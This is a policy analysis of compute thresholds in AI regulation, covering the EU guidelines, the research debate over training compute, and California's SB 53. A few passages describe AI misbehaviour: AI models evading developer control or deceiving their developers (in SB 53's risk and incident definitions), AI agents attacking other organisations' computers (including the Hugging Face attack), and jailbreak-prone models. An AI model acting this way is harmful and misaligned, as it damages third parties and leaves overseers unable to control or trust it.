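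The counting rules would be more useful if the Commission verified providers' estimates. A provider just under 10^25 currently estimates its own compute, with a 30 per cent margin and some discretion over what counts as research. The Commission could ask for estimates based on both hardware and architecture and investigate large differences, or compare the figures with a cloud company's records. Its known plans concern testing the models themselves. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure environments to examine the most advanced models. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

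The Commission has added explanations to the guidelines, and its website still presents the July 2025 text as current. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a document in which the AI Office answers common questions about the definitions and compute thresholds. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, set up a pool of experts on classifying models, and the Commission used their advice in writing the guidelines. The centre also published the studies discussed earlier on capability scores and user numbers, either of which could supplement compute. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities and says it will keep looking for other criteria, particularly ones that smaller companies could apply easily.

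## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models, 2024 to 2026

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute as a proxy for capability, and since 2024 researchers have disagreed about how well this works. Compute still separates the few dozen largest models from the thousands of others, but it has become less reliable for ranking the leading models. The same number of operations also produces a more capable model each year.

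### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute works better than any other measure as a first filter, because developers know it early and outsiders can check it. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold leaves out startups and universities.

Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to evade. With a given design and training method, a company that cuts its training run short to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model. It could deliberately score low on a capability test without weakening the model. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, but Heim and Koessler see this as ordinary technical progress, not evasion. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds give companies one more reason to look for such methods. The extra incentive is probably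 small for a company that could already save tens of millions of dollars by training more efficiently.

Heim and Koessler also think a crude measure should trigger only light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. They would let the test results determine whether the developer has to do anything more burdensome. Regulators in other fields work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, although platforms do not become harmful at exactly that size.

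Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a current model, argues that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear first in the largest models. It concedes that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

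Hooker points to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best average score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. She credits cleaner data, fine-tuning, distillation and other techniques that can substitute for size or long training. She expects a new architecture to change the relationship between compute and performance again, as deep neural networks did after 2012.

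These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they are based on parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. By the rule of thumb, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes more compute than training one with 70 billion parameters on 3 trillion. Many of the comparisons are also between newer and older models. Those show that training methods improve, which Heim and Koessler accept, but not that a small model can beat a large one built with the same methods.

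Hooker's stronger argument is that lawmakers can't reliably predict how much compute a dangerous ability requires, which they would need to know to justify a particular threshold. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but they are much less reliable for particular skills. Programming ability has improved fairly predictably with compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than a hundred models, because each data point requires training another model. Hooker objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 instead of some other number.

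Hooker criticizes the threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models in Biden's executive order. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, but she does not think it posed a clearly different risk from earlier models. Galactica-120B can also work with biological sequences, but it probably escaped this threshold because such sequences were not its main training data. Hooker adds that the operation count does not reflect safety training. If two developers use the same compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, a compute threshold treats both models as equally risky.

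Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but neglects the limited role that thresholds can play. They agree that scaling laws may stop holding, but expect the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Despite their different conclusions, both sides consider compute too crude to use alone and want thresholds to change over time. As in the dispute over SB 1047, how much an unexplained threshold matters seems to depend on how burdensome the duties above it are.

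### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the size of training runs

OpenAI's 2025 releases suggest that the leading models are not always those trained with the most compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, the model it was meant to improve on. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 operations to pre-train GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

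In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations: GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. If the estimates are right, a law that relied on this threshold alone would have covered GPT-4.5 but not its successor.

This seems to be because OpenAI found a way to improve its models with less compute. Epoch AI thinks the company concentrated on post-training, the stages after the large pre-training run, and had not yet learned how to use much more compute there productively. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

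Within one generation of training methods, more compute still produces a better model. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Their training methods were probably similar because they came out so close together, so differences in their scores mostly reflect differences in compute. The post extends the trend between compute and scores to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and finds that GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or slightly better. Compute is a poorer guide to capability when companies use different methods or divide their compute differently between the stages of training.

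Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once OpenAI had learned how to scale post-training. Epoch's comparison also counted only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's annual spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A measure that included this research might have ranked the two models correctly, but it would reflect the company's research more than either model.

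In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much, and at most about 14 per cent for any large model they knew of. The case for this recommendation also weakens as companies put more of their compute into post-training.

Smaller models raise the same problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by experts whom Newsom commissioned after his veto, lists Alibaba's QwQ-32B among notable frontier models as of March 2025. By the rule of thumb, a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations and 520 trillion to reach 10^26. For comparison, Qwen3-8B was trained on only 36 trillion. Unless its post-training used unusually large amounts of compute, QwQ-32B was therefore probably below both thresholds, even though the experts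 counted it among the most capable models.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might become unable to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 operations because models trained with that much compute have an ability it considers dangerous. The table shows how much compute would later produce the same ability.

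| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest rate of efficiency gains, threefold a year, a developer could reach the dangerous level two years later with about a ninth of the threshold compute. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, the original training run would have cost about $70 million. With those gains and the fall in compute prices they estimate, reaching the same ability two years later would cost about $4 million.

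The range of estimates is a problem for regulators. To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold after two years to 1.1 × 10^25 under the lowest estimate, or to 2.8 × 10^22 under the highest. The second figure is below the level at which the European Commission considers a model general-purpose.

Heim and Koessler treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a compute threshold might need to fall. The threshold could fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise if society gets better at defending itself, because a given ability would then be less dangerous. Lowering the threshold in step with efficiency would also bring many startups and universities within its scope. *The Closing Window*, however, warns that regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous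 model on a single consumer graphics card.

More efficient training methods are less of a problem for a compute threshold meant only to identify the leading models. The companies with the most compute can use these methods too, so they may stay ahead even as everyone improves. But their models will then be far more capable than the ones lawmakers had in mind when they set the threshold.

### Inference, distillation and open models

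Inference means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Extra computation at this stage can improve the results without changing the model's training compute. For example, a model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which a program picks the best.

*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 if the model can reason longer or try repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, not experimental. Hooker cites a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, as do Heim and Koessler, who read it as showing that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, could perform like one trained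 with 10^26.

Hooker concludes from that study that training compute leaves out much of what makes a model risky. Heim and Koessler draw a different conclusion because they expect larger models to benefit at least as much from the same techniques, so a small model would rarely overtake one trained with a hundred times more compute. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future techniques. That would help account for the general rise in ability, but it would also cover more harmless models.

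Distillation and reuse of existing models can also produce comparable capabilities with substantially less compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the EU's capability condition might still cover such a model. A law with only a compute threshold has no other way to cover a model that falls below it.

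According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a personal computer trail the frontier by a year or less on several common measures. Some of these measures are tests of knowledge or rankings by users, and the gap could be wider for long, difficult tasks. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, so a model that runs on a personal computer can easily fall below both thresholds.

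How serious this is depends on the threshold's purpose. A compute threshold may still work for making someone examine a dangerous ability when it first appears, because a distilled model has to be trained on the outputs of a capable one, and an open model usually follows a larger one. If the aim is to keep the ability out of dangerous hands, the threshold probably gives a government less than a year before the ability appears in models the law does not cover.

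### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run will be a hundredth of the new largest run about twenty months later.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in an Epoch AI database of notable models, and proceeded in three steps:

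- They projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1 times a year in their central case. This combines a detailed forecast of 3.4 with a historical rate of 6.3, giving the first three times as much weight.
- They assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
- They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90 per cent of it.

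In the simulation, the largest model's share of each year's training compute varied between 5 and 50 per cent. A small share means that several companies can afford to train models of that size, so more models are near the frontier. For each size band, the program drew models at random until it had used up the band's compute. It ran the simulation 1,000 times.

The table gives the median result and, in brackets, the range containing 90 per cent of the simulations. The first three rows are running totals, while the last counts only models released that year.

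| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27, total | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The medians imply that about 22 new models passed the EU threshold in 2025 and that about 48 will do so in 2028. If the threshold were instead a tenth of the largest model's training compute, the number would stay at around 15 a year. The median forecast has three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. Llama 3.1 405B would still be above the EU threshold, despite having used less than a two-hundredth of the compute of any of those three.

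Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90 per cent ranges. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had used data from the same years to build the model, so the test mainly shows that it fits the past. For 2024, which they had left out of the fit, the method predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. However, they had set the size of that year's largest model to its recorded value.

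Later counts are hard to compare with the forecast. Kumar and Manning cite about 30 public models above 10^25 in April 2025, while CSIS reports about 18 in May 2026, three of them above 10^26. The number of models ever trained can't fall, so CSIS was probably using a shorter list. Still, its count of three models above 10^26 is at the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025 and far below the forecast median for the end of 2026.

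The forecast may have assumed that too much compute goes to training large models. Media reports cited by Epoch AI indicate that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments. It also had to serve its customers, which left little room for 40 per cent to go to training released models. On the other hand, the database leaves out models that are not notable, so Kumar and Manning expect their medians to be too low. They also warn that the totals do not show how many models the EU will regulate, because some will never be offered there and companies that modify existing models may add others.

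### Thresholds that move

Kumar and Manning describe how the moving threshold that Heim and Koessler mention could work. Every three months, a regulator would look up the largest existing model. For the next three months, the rules would apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that one. The regulator could then expect a fairly steady workload.

The weakness of a relative threshold, as with the moving reading of the Bletchley Declaration, is that a model's status depends on its competitors. Suppose one company trains a disappointing model with 2 × 10^27 operations. The threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and a rival's better model, trained with 10^26, falls below it. The example of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 shows that this is a practical concern. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on whether the danger comes from a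 model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier.

Hooker proposes a different moving threshold that would select the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, according to an index of several measures. The EU defines the risk of poverty similarly, as an income below 60 per cent of the median, so the figure moves as wages grow. She would also compare models with others of their kind, so that a biological model would not have to be as large as a chatbot to meet the threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay to recommend dynamic thresholds and additional measures to policymakers.

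The problem with a percentage is that the number of models it covers depends on how many the regulator counts. If 1,000 models are in the ranking, the top 5 per cent contains 50. If developers release another 1,000 small models, the top 5 per cent contains 100, even though nothing has changed at the frontier. The regulator would also need data on every model in the ranking, including those it does not otherwise regulate.

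### Capability tests and effective compute

Testing models directly would account for efficiency gains and distillation, since a capable model would qualify however its developer made it. But testing can't identify models before they are trained, and the results can mislead in the ways described earlier. If, as Hooker argues, nobody can reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce, a developer also can't use predicted abilities to decide whether the run needs special security.

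Researchers have tried to combine compute and capability in a measure called effective compute. It estimates how much compute a model would have needed to perform as well if it had been trained with the methods of a chosen earlier model. If a developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations and its methods are three times as efficient as the earlier model's, the effective compute is 6 × 10^25 operations. A threshold based on effective compute would not need lowering each time training became more efficient.

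Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute, which adjusts training compute for efficiency, yet. The adjustment depends on a measure of performance, and researchers don't agree on which one to use. A model may be three times as efficient at predicting text but ten times as efficient at mathematics. If the measure is a set of tests, it has the same weaknesses as any capability test. Outsiders would also need information about training methods that companies want to keep secret.

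Heim and Koessler would instead apply a compute threshold first and capability tests afterwards, perhaps with the number of users as another criterion. This order still misses capable models below the threshold, a gap SB 1047 also had.

### Counting computation at use

Lawmakers could also set a compute threshold for inference. *Beyond Training* compares existing compute thresholds and finds that all of them base duties only on training compute. Even the most detailed technical defence of the EU threshold leaves enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem.

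One difficulty with counting total inference compute is that it mostly reflects a model's popularity. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. A service that gives a billion such answers a day would reach 10^26 operations in about 500 days, even if every question were harmless. Using the same model to make 10,000 attempts at a dangerous problem, at 100,000 tokens each, would take only 2 × 10^20 operations.

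A limit on the computation used for a single task would address the concern more directly, but users could split a task into smaller ones, and a regulator or cloud company would have to know which requests belonged together. A developer also can't tell before release how much computation its customers will use. If a model's weights are public, anyone with enough chips can run it privately, and the developer may never find out.

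## California's SB 53, 2025: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom's group of experts published in June 2025. Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. Training compute determines which models and developers the law covers, and revenue determines how much each developer has to do.

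### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

The California Report sorts thresholds by what they measure and finds a parallel for each in older regulation:

- *Developer-level* thresholds measure the company, for example by its number of employees. US workplace-safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records.
- *Cost-level* thresholds measure what went into a model, such as training compute. Under the Clean Air Act, some plants need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, and others if they could emit 250.
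- *Model-level* thresholds measure what a model can do, for example in a test of finding software flaws. US limits on lead in children's products similarly depend on laboratory tests.
- *Impact-level* thresholds measure how widely people use a model, or whether they use it for decisions about jobs, housing or health.

The experts advised lawmakers to start with a law's purpose. To protect startups, a law can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To prevent misuse, it can rely on tests of the dangerous ability. They said lawmakers should then check how early and how easily the chosen quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify the result. They cited New York's experience with an earlier AI policy as a warning that a law may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

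The experts were wary of general measures of company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a very influential model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have few employees by some standards. A size test could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Like Heim and Koessler, the experts thought training compute should serve only as a first filter. They found tests of risk and measures of impact more promising, but saw no agreement on which tests to trust, and noted that the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it. Lawmakers needed a way to replace whatever measure they chose, as well as a way to update its threshold.

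SB 53 follows only part of this advice. Its first test is compute, but its second is revenue, the kind of general company measure the experts had warned about. Combining the two solves one of the problems they raised, since an oil company with billions in revenue has no duties unless it trains a very large model. The combination does less to address the risk from a small company with a dangerous model.

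### The enacted definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) starts by defining a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model must meet all three conditions, so narrow systems like AlphaFold fall outside the definition, as they do in the EU.

A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". For example, a model pre-trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would qualify if its developer then used 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, because the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no training-cost threshold, so falling compute prices do not remove models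 from the definition.

A **frontier developer** is a person, in practice a company, that has trained or started to train a frontier model. The definition does not depend on where the company is based. It also sets no time limit, so a company that once trained a frontier model seems to remain a frontier developer even if it later builds only small models.

A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same party. A frontier developer with $20 million in revenue is therefore large if it belongs to a group with $2 billion in revenue. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer.

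Because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company is not immediately classified as a large frontier developer. An independent developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would become one in January 2028, and it might release several frontier models before then. A company could also raise billions from investors and spend the money on training without crossing the threshold, because investment is not revenue. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer would cover that company.

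### What each tier has to do

| | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same facts, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
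| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Same |
| False or misleading statements | Prohibited about catastrophic risk | Also prohibited about its compliance with its own framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against employees who work on these risks | Same, with an anonymous internal reporting channel |
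| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Publish it, comply with it and review it every year |
| Risks from using its own models internally | No duty | Send summaries of its assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework is a public document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must cover, among other things, which abilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards but must then follow the framework.

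Smaller frontier developers have light duties, and the state has little means of enforcing them. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty only from a large frontier developer, so a smaller one faces no fine under the act for failing to publish a transparency report or report an incident. Its employees can still sue over retaliation and may recover their legal fees.

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a frontier model available to others, and access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A smaller frontier developer that keeps a powerful model for its own use therefore does not have to publish anything about it. A large frontier developer must still cover internal use in its framework and in its summaries to the state.

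### How the bill narrowed in 2025

The bill gained its two tiers late in the drafting. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 16 July, *SB 53* (2025), the bill then had a single category, "large developer". It covered anyone, regardless of size, who had trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. To avoid overburdening startups, the committee added a condition that the developer have at least $100 million in annual revenue. A company with less revenue would have had no duties under the bill.

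Amendments of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and put lighter duties on frontier developers below it. In its second analysis, dated 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the higher threshold among changes that narrowed the bill. That is true for a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue, which moved from the full duties to the lighter ones, but a developer with $50 million gained duties it would not have had under the July amendments.

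The September amendments also exempted models below the compute threshold from the bill's duties. Under the July draft, a company became a large developer by training one very large model, and its duties then applied to all its foundation models, although its safety protocol could explain why it left some out. A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would have been included if its developer had also trained a very large one. Under the enacted law, the framework, transparency reports and compulsory incident reports cover only frontier models. The state encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

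The whistleblower rules still use the wider approach, referring to "foundation models". An employee who works on these risks at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from one of the company's small models. The two parts of the act may differ because nobody updated the whistleblower rules, but the difference makes some sense because an employee may learn of a danger that a model's training compute doesn't indicate.

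The third change concerned who could revise the definitions. The July draft allowed the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027. But if the Attorney General found that poorly funded developers, or developers far behind the frontier, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, he had to propose a solution to the Legislature rather than add them to the category himself. The September amendments removed this power and required the Department of Technology to make annual recommendations instead.

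Other amendments dropped the yearly outside audits that were to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee described what remained as a "very light-touch approach".

### When planned compute counts

A company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Planning to train such a model is not enough, whereas the European Commission expects some providers to notify it before training begins. Because the transparency report is due only at release, gaining this status when training starts mostly affects incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the framework required of large companies.

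The act has no rule on how firm the intention must be. A company that budgeted 9 × 10^25 operations but kept open the option of training for longer could reasonably claim to be outside the definition until it decided to continue or its total passed 10^26. A company that planned to use 2 × 10^26 and abandoned the run at 3 × 10^25 would probably leave the category, since it would not have used the required amount and would no longer intend to.

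The act's rule for counting compute covers reinforcement learning, so it probably includes the compute a model uses to generate its attempts during that stage. The rule does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data before training, to train discarded branches or to train the parent model in distillation. The act gives no state agency a specific power to fill these gaps, so developers have to estimate the compute themselves, without an equivalent of the Commission's guidelines.

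### Fine-tuning another company's frontier model

SB 53 omits the compute and dollar thresholds that SB 1047 had set for deciding when someone who fine-tuned a model became responsible for it. Suppose one company trains a freely downloadable model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a startup fine-tunes it with 10^22. The startup's version seems to be a frontier model, because its compute total includes the original training run. It is less clear whether the startup is a frontier developer.

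The definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The startup itself used only 10^22 operations, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer. A stricter reading would also count the original company's operations, because the definition refers back to a total that includes them. That would make many hobbyists and small firms frontier developers, which is hard to reconcile with the Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

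The natural reading also has a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.3 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used 10^26 operations, so neither is a frontier developer. The European Commission's one-third rule can leave a similar gap near the EU threshold.

The act also leaves unclear how far the original developer is responsible for versions that others make. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked the Legislature to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but the final text has no such exclusion. The act defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification, and a developer's catastrophic risks include foreseeable ones from deployment. A large frontier developer that releases its weights should therefore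 consider what happens if someone removes the safeguards. However, incident reports cover only "its frontier models", and a court might not treat another company's modified version as one of the original developer's models. The California Report had called rules for modified models essential to keeping duties proportionate.

### How "catastrophic risk" limits the duties

Danger plays no part in SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The act's definition of catastrophic risk instead limits what developers have to assess and report. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

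- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Some very serious harms do not meet this definition. A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage is excluded if a criminal gang closely directs the model, because the model is then under human oversight. The July draft would have included this case, because it covered assisting in a cyberattack. If a model's bad medical advice kills 200 people in separate cases, those deaths are excluded because they do not arise from a single incident. The act also excludes falls in share prices and information that people could easily find in similar form elsewhere. The final definition is wider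 than the July draft in one respect, because it lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

The Legislature also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The July version of the bill counted any theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident", as well as a loss of control that damaged property. Under the enacted law, a theft or loss of control must cause death or bodily injury to count, unless it meets another part of the definition. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

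In 2026, attacks by AI agents on other organisations' computers tested this wording. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the law set a high bar for reporting and that advocates of stricter rules wanted it lowered. If an attack injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, the developer would probably have to report it only if the clause on deception applied. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), Newsom used his executive order of 18 September to ask for a definition that would include loss-of-control incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

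### Criticism of the scope

The California Legislature deliberately left many developers out of SB 53. According to its findings, it wanted to warn the public about "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that those companies' models might later pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

A month after the signing, when only a few models were above the threshold of 10^26 operations, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models were below it. US government tests had found those models far more vulnerable than similar American ones to hijacking and to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Weak safeguards do not make a model capable of causing a catastrophe, but they would matter a great deal if more efficient training produced that capability below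 the threshold, which the Carnegie Endowment also thought possible.

Business groups made a similar point for different reasons. In the letter that the committee summarised in September, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and quoted the California Report's warning about size tests. They said the bill covered only models from companies with at least $500 million in revenue. This overlooked the lighter tier, but they were right that only large companies would have to publish anything about catastrophic risk. Like the approach in Newsom's veto message, their alternative would have required someone to test many small companies' models to find the risky ones. They also thought the bill's penalties were too harsh and its reporting too frequent.

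Anthropic supported the bill and said that its requirements would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, so complying would probably cost it little. It also supported the exemptions, arguing that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models. That prediction depends on the price of compute. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental prices, a well-funded company with almost no sales could already afford a run of 10^26 operations.

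For the lower tier, leaving out a dangerous model is a more serious problem than covering too many companies, because the developer of a harmless frontier model has to do little more than publish a web page with some basic facts. Since these duties are light, the legislature could have set a lower compute threshold, but that would also have brought more of the large companies' models under the heavier duties.

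### Revising the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the three definitions. The act specifies that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria closely follow the California Report. The department must also align its proposals with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

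The Governor of California (2025) presented this review as a way to keep the law responsive, and the National Law Review expects the law's scope to change over time. But the department can only make recommendations, which the Legislature may ignore, and any change needs a new act. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold itself. The Legislature can go further and replace compute with a different measure, and the committee expected that the department might propose criteria based on capabilities.

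The department's instructions seem better suited to raising the threshold than to lowering it, because the department must keep the definitions at the frontier, which rises as companies train larger models. A proposal to cover a cheap but dangerous model from a company well behind the leaders would fit those instructions poorly, even though the Legislature foresaw the need for such coverage in its findings.

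In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of companies as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Their summary doesn't make that choice or propose a new threshold. They describe the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks, with companies disclosing what they know and government bodies checking it. If that is the purpose, there is a case for asking smaller frontier developers for more than a release date and a list of languages, since they may have evidence nobody else has. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the choice of companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the California Report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is at OpenAI.

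The state may soon add much heavier duties. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released proposals from a new group of experts. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the proposals would require models to be tested by independent auditors, shorten the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and let officials order an emergency shutdown. Legislators could introduce bills as early as 7 December.

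Legislators would need to decide the scope of any such bill separately. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes baseline standards for "all AI companies", while CalMatters reports that developers of "large AI systems" would have to show that they can shut their models down. Neither phrase matches a category in SB 53. A threshold that works for a disclosure law may also be unsuitable for compulsory testing, which would cost the developer of a harmless model far more than publishing a web page.

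## New York, Illinois and South Korea, 2025 and 2026

New York and Illinois have followed California in regulating developers of frontier models, and their definitions now closely match SB 53's. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, with a different definition in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and rewrote the act the following winter. Illinois copied most of California's wording and added compulsory audits. South Korea uses the same compute figure, 10^26 operations, but adds other conditions.

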